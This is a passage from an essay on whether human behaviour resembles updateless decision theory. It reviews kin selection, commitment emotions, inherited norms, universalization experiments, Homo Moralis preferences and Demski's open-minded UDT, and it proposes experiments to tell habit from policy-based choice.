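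Siblings provide another such case. Suppose r is 0.5, the payoffs are again 3, 1, 4 and 0, and a woman learns that her brother has already cooperated. If she follows EDT and cares only about her own payoff, she defects to get 4 instead of 3. But cooperating would lower her payoff by 1 and raise his by 3, so by Hamilton's rule selection favours it. If she instead values his payoff half as much as her own, she compares 3 + 1.5 with 4 + 0 and cooperates. Selection among relatives would therefore favour concern for her brother over selfish evidential reasoning. It also does not directly explain the disjunction effect, which Shafir and Tversky found among strangers.

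## Can norms and inherited priors make people act as if updateless?

People learn rules from their parents and neighbours, such as keeping promises and repaying favours, and often follow them at a cost to themselves. Someone who follows such a rule may act as UDT recommends without comparing any policies, because the rule reflects how earlier people fared with it. This can happen with risks that members of a community face separately, but hardly with events that occur only once. Even then, the behaviour looks much like an ordinary wish to keep one's word.

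### How people come to keep a costly rule

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as anger and guilt solve commitment problems, in which people would gain by committing now to do something they will later have no reason to do. In one of his examples, a thief wants to steal a $200 briefcase. The owner could get it back by going to court, but would lose $300 in earnings that day. An owner who cares only about money won't go, so a thief who knows this has nothing to fear.

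Suppose thieves rob calm owners half the time but hot-tempered ones only 5% of the time. A calm owner then loses 0.5 × $200 = $100 on average, and a hot-tempered one loses 0.05 × $300 = $15. Going to court is the better policy, although it costs an extra $100 whenever a theft actually happens. An owner following UDT with these figures in his prior would go. So might an owner who has never thought about policies:

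1. As a boy, long before anyone robs him, he learns never to let a theft pass.
2. His elders teach him this because families known for hitting back have lost less over the years, and other families have copied them.
3. When a thief takes his briefcase, he is too angry to care about the $300.
4. He goes to court and ends up $100 poorer than if he had let the matter drop.

Guilt can likewise make people keep promises. Nora, who borrowed her fare home from a stranger, feels guilt only after she has the money, when repaying it can no longer affect whether she gets the loan. People who felt such guilt in the past presumably found it easier to borrow. Gratitude can also make people return favours they never promised to return, such as a lift out of the desert.

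Frank's account requires other people to detect the emotion, perhaps from facial expressions that are hard to control. If thieves can't tell hot-tempered owners from calm ones, they rob each type half the time, and on average the hot-tempered owner loses $150 and the calm owner $100. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* by Le Pargneux (2025), a review of research on morality as a kind of agreement, also describes a rival theory that people use anger to bargain for better treatment in future. If that is why the owner goes to court, CDT may also recommend going.

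Children seem to acquire such rules early. In one experiment that Le Pargneux reviews, pairs of children played a game and the researchers offered one child a bribe to stop. Five-year-olds were less likely to take it if they had committed, even implicitly, to playing together than if they were only playing side by side. In another, 5-year-olds kept an agreement to play the way their partner preferred, but 3-year-olds did not. The samples were small, and the age difference could reflect maturing as well as teaching.

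### Which policies can a community learn?

Suppose Omega meets everyone in a large village once and tosses a separate coin for each person. People who would pay $100 on heads gain $4,950 on average, and people who would refuse gain nothing. If villagers copy whichever custom has left its followers better off on average, paying will spread. Villagers whose coins land heads will then hand over $100 because they see paying as the decent thing to do.

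Now suppose Omega tosses a single coin for the whole village, and it lands heads. Everyone who pays is $100 poorer than everyone who refuses, so the custom of paying dies out, even though UDT still recommends paying. Villagers can only learn from results that someone in the village got, and nobody got tails. Imitation also wouldn't teach people to pay if Omega used a digit of π instead of a coin, because the digit is the same for everyone.

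Customs can also survive without benefiting anyone. Boyd and Richerson argued in 1992 that punishment can sustain cooperation in large groups, or any other behaviour, if people also punish those who fail to punish. A burdensome rule may therefore have survived because it is a good policy or only because it is well enforced.

### When others reward the act

Much of this teaching works through approval. In Oesterheld's analysis, whether the overseer's way of judging determines what the agent does depends on what the overseer can see. Suppose a daughter who wants her father's praise faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time.

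If the father sees how much money she wins and praises her accordingly, her choice depends on her own decision theory. She takes one box if she follows EDT and two if she follows CDT. If the winnings instead go into an account he can't see, he has to base his praise on her choice alone. If he uses EDT, he values one box at $900,000 and two boxes at $101,000. She then takes one box even if she follows CDT, because doing so causes him to praise her more.

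A father who accepts CDT still agrees that a daughter who took one box is probably rich. If he bases his praise on how well he thinks she has done, he will teach her to take one box. To teach her to take two, he has to base it on something other than his best estimate of her winnings. So people who approve of acts that are usually signs of success may teach others to choose evidentially, whatever decision theory they accept themselves.

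Oesterheld analyses only EDT and CDT, though he notes that an overseer could also reward an act regardless of its consequences. Neighbours usually judge debtors this way, thinking well of those who repay and badly of those who don't, without asking what good each repayment did. If Nora wants their good opinion and they will hear about the loan, she should repay it according to CDT. Her conduct matches a policy that may have proved useful generations ago, but her own reason for repaying is causal. If nobody will hear about the loan, she no longer has that reason, unless she would feel guilty about not repaying.

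When breaking a rule does no harm, approval can support the rule only if people still disapprove of breaking it. If they judged by results alone, they would excuse the breach.

### "What if everyone did that?"

In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) tested how people judge actions that do no harm unless many people take them. Participants read about John, one of 20 holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A new hook would let him catch far more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad will happen, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. John has asked all the others and knows that none of them will use it, and no rule forbids the hook.

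In one version, the others don't want more fish, while in the other they would all like to use the hook but have decided not to because they worry about depleting the fish. John's act is equally harmless in both, yet 76% of participants found it acceptable in the first version and only 44% in the second (608 participants in total). Levine and colleagues think that many participants imagined what would happen if everyone felt free to use the hook. John would still be the only one using it in the first version, but in the second so many people would use it that the lake would run out of fish.

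These verdicts resemble those of the evidential version of UDT. Once John knows what the others will do, his choice is no longer evidence about theirs, so EDT and CDT both permit him to use the hook. Before he asked, his policy was evidence about what 19 people with the same desire and worry would do. From that earlier standpoint, using the hook might have been correlated with an empty lake. If the others had no interest in the hook, his policy was little evidence of what they would do.

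Two further experiments weaken the resemblance. In one, with 250 participants, the others avoided the hook out of commitment to traditional fishing and didn't know the hook could endanger the fish. Their reasoning had little in common with John's, so even beforehand his policy was weak evidence about their behaviour. Still, only 51% found his act acceptable, compared with 93% when the hook couldn't harm the fish however many people used it. Participants seem to have imagined everyone acting alike whether or not the choices were linked.

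In the other, John ran a tour boat and wanted to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if too many people used it. He would lose nothing if the fish died, so a selfish John following UDT would use the oil. But participants accepted this less often when the fishermen wanted to use it too (42%) than when they didn't (71%). They were considering everyone's interests, which an agent following UDT would do only if it valued those interests.

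Not everyone judges this way. When Levine and colleagues asked 350 people about the hook six times, varying how many others wanted it, 55% always accepted John's act and 18% never did. Only 27% changed their answer, mostly at the point where the number became dangerous. Children aged 4 to 11 showed a similar but weaker pattern in a story about taking stones from a path. In a queue-jumping study described by Le Pargneux, people's verdicts were most closely related to what they thought would happen if everyone could jump the queue in such cases.

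All these participants were judging somebody else, so the results are poor evidence of how people act when their own money is at stake, but better evidence of what other people would approve of.

### A preference for acting as one would want others to act

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe a person who applies a similar test to her own conduct. Write π(a, b) for her payoff when she does a and the other player does b. She maximises

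(1 − k) · π(a, b) + k · π(a, a).

Alger and Weibull asked which preferences would prevail if people's payoffs determined how far their preferences spread and nobody could see anyone else's preferences. They found that a mixture of selfishness and a kind of morality would prevail, with k as the weight on morality. A person with k = 0 is selfish, while a person with k = 1 does whatever would be best for her if the other player did the same. The value of k that prevails depends on how often people meet others with the same preferences. The formula is Grafen's weighted average, with k in place of relatedness.

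In a prisoner's dilemma, a moralist gives weight k to what she would get if the other player matched her choice, and the remaining weight to what she expects against someone who chooses independently. Daley and Sadowski's model of magical thinking uses α in the same way. If k equals α, a moralist and an evidential reasoner with the same beliefs about independent opponents make the same choices.

A moralist and an evidential reasoner can both cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma while expecting different outcomes. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that the moralist and the evidential reasoner are both sure that an opponent who chooses independently will defect. With k = 0.4, the moralist values cooperating at 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and defecting at 1, so she cooperates even though she expects to get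 nothing. An evidential reasoner with α = 0.4 also cooperates, but she thinks that if she does, there is a 40% chance that the other player will too. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to ask what they expect.

In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, Van Leeuwen and Alger (2021) had 136 people at Tilburg University play 18 games in which one player moves first and the other responds. Participants chose what to do in both roles before learning which one they had, then stated how they thought others would choose, with a reward for accuracy. Their model also allowed for people liking or disliking being ahead or behind.

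| Assumption | Estimated k for the group |
|---|---|
| People dislike risk and hold the beliefs they stated | 0.21 |
| People are indifferent to risk and hold the beliefs they stated | 0.10 |
| People dislike risk and have correct beliefs | 0.36 |

These figures come from the 109 participants whose choices gave estimates of a reasonable size. The best individual model included k for 34 of them and was pure self-interest for 37. The draft found one type of person who disliked inequality and another who was spiteful, both with a positive k. In Van Leeuwen and Alger's published version (2024), the types instead combine moral concern with a dislike of being ahead, behind or both. The finding of moral concern therefore seems more stable than the other findings, although its estimated size depends on the assumptions.

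In one of the trust games, a k of about 0.2 is roughly what it takes to make sharing worthwhile. If the first player doesn't trust the second, each gets 30 points. If she does, the second can share, so that each gets 70, or keep 80 and leave the first with 20. A player who would trust, and expects the other player to, gives up 10 points by sharing in the second role, or 5 on average across both roles. But against a copy of herself, she would average 70 by sharing and 50 by keeping. She therefore shares if 20k ≥ 5(1 − k), which means k ≥ 0.2. In that game, 51% shared, compared with only 18% in the game where sharing meant giving up 40 points, though generosity would also predict a drop.

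Such a person gives weight to what she would have received in the other role, as someone following UDT might. But the participants hadn't yet learned their roles, so nobody had to follow the rule after learning it would cost money.

The beliefs that van Leeuwen and Alger measured can't rule out evidential reasoning either. Suppose an evidential reasoner expects 70% of others to cooperate if she does and 30% if she doesn't. After cooperating, she reports 70%. A selfish player who expected 70% to cooperate whatever she did would have defected, so under their model the researchers would attribute her cooperation to morality. To distinguish the two explanations, they would also have to ask what she would have expected if she had defected.

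### Can an updateless agent learn?

A rule that reflects past experience may be out of date, and UDT has a more extreme form of this problem. To learn about an unfamiliar world, an agent needs a broad prior, which gives some probability to many possibilities. Demski argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that a UDT agent with such a prior may never learn, because it keeps giving weight to strange possibilities that its experience has ruled out.

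In his example, the agent might have found itself in Lizard World, where the lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update. Suppose the prior gives this one chance in a thousand, and the lizards pay $10 million to people who would refuse Omega on Earth. Refusing is then worth 0.001 × $10,000,000 = $10,000, and paying is worth 0.999 × $4,950, or about $4,945. UDT therefore recommends refusing, even to someone who has lived on Earth for 50 years and seen no sign of the lizards. An agent following EDT would have updated on that experience and stopped taking Lizard World into account. Other imaginary rulers might reward the opposite policy and cancel out the lizards' reward, but this isn't guaranteed.

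In Demski's other example, Omega asks for $100 every week because of a single coin toss, and would have paid $10,000 every week if the coin had landed the other way. If paying once is the best policy, so is paying forever. Demski suspects that many people who would pay in the first week would feel foolish by the hundredth.

He considers an agent that updates on facts after a delay. At time t, it follows UDT with the beliefs it had at an earlier time f(t), which also moves forward. The agent eventually takes every fact into account, so it stops paying for the old toss, but it can still pay for a new one.

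Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, had already proposed something similar for reasoning about mathematics. The agent does a little computation, then uses the resulting beliefs to pick a policy for how to use the results of further computation. When Omega's bet depends on a digit of π, the agent pays if the digit was too hard to work out at the early stage. Picking the policy earlier also lets the agent pay when the digit is easier to work out, but it must then rely on cruder beliefs. Demski offers no principled way to choose the stage. Martín Soto argued in the comments that no fully general way can exist, because an agent would already have to know which information it was better off ignoring.

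A different proposal treats the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega will come five times, the agent has $500 in either world, and the bargain maximises the product of the agent's final wealth in the two worlds. Paying twice gives $300 × $20,500, slightly more than the $200 × $30,500 from paying three times, and paying all five times leaves the agent with nothing in one world. The agent therefore pays twice, making a limited sacrifice for the world that didn't happen.

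### Could inherited norms serve as a prior?

Norms change more slowly than a person's beliefs, so they could provide the kind of delay Demski wants. For example, families in a valley without courts might avenge thefts themselves. After courts arrived, revenge would do more harm than it prevents, but children would go on learning the old rule for a generation or two. During that time, people would act on what their grandparents knew. If people abandoned the rule as soon as it stopped benefiting them in a particular case, it could never have deterred anyone.

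Strictly, though, a norm is part of a policy, not a set of probabilities like a prior. The rule that Nora should repay strangers doesn't include any estimate of how often strangers lend. She inherited the rule without the calculation behind it, so she can't easily correct it when the facts change. And if the rule is the best policy under anyone's prior, it is under her great-grandparents', but UDT tells her to use her own.

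Nobody chose this inheritance as a whole. Some rules spread because they helped the people who followed them, others because powerful people enforced them, and some by accident. The economist Ken Binmore, whose work Le Pargneux reviews, thinks that fairness norms select one of the many efficient ways a society could organise itself, and that the standard for comparing people's interests varies between cultures. A person's upbringing would then affect both which outcomes she expects and whose gains she counts.

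Levine and colleagues note that if norms last, it should generally be because nobody can gain by breaking them on their own. CDT also recommends following such norms, because breaking them brings punishment or a bad reputation. These norms would make people look updateless only where the usual penalty is missing, as it is for Nora. People may still follow the norm there just because they learned it elsewhere.

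### Habit, taste or policy?

If Nora repays out of habit, she isn't choosing a policy, and if she repays because she would hate to break her word, CDT recommends repaying too. So she doesn't seem to be reasoning as UDT would in either case, and Vanberg's finding that people keep promises for their own sake supports this. That still leaves open the as-if claim that people's habits and tastes lead them to roughly the acts UDT would recommend, including in situations other than those that produced the habits and tastes.

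At least some people do more than follow rules out of habit. In one set of experiments in Le Pargneux's review, a stranger offers someone a large sum to alter a neighbour's property without permission, for instance by painting the neighbour's house blue. About a third of participants applied the rule against touching other people's property whatever the sum. Another third always considered what the neighbour would have agreed to. The rest relied on the rule when little was at stake and considered agreement when a lot was. Two-thirds could therefore consider the rule's purpose, though it is easier to agree to a profitable exception than to keep a rule at a loss.

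An experimenter could separate habit from updateless choice by varying how familiar a situation looks and whether a policy of following the rule would, judged beforehand, benefit the participant. For example, in a familiar-looking case with no such benefit, a participant might make a promise that the other player reads only after deciding whether to trust her. Habit and a taste for honesty would still lead her to keep the promise, but UDT would give a selfish person no reason to.

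The opposite case would be unfamiliar to participants, and giving up money in it would be worthwhile only when judged before the outcome is known. Suppose a computer draws red or blue with equal probability. On blue, participants win €20 if a program has predicted from a questionnaire that they would give up €2 on red. If the program is right 70% of the time, a policy of giving up the money is worth 0.5 × 0.7 × €20 − 0.5 × €2 = €6, and a policy of keeping it is worth 0.5 × 0.3 × €20 = €3. The experimenter would then show some participants red and ask for the €2.

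This choice involves no promise to keep, no favour to return and no second player who might act as the participant does, so even a person with a high k has no reason to pay. If more people gave up the €2 when the prize on blue was larger or the program more accurate, habit and taste would be poor explanations. Levine and colleagues' story about the hook is the nearest existing test, since people had no ready-made rule for that situation, but participants judged only what John should do.
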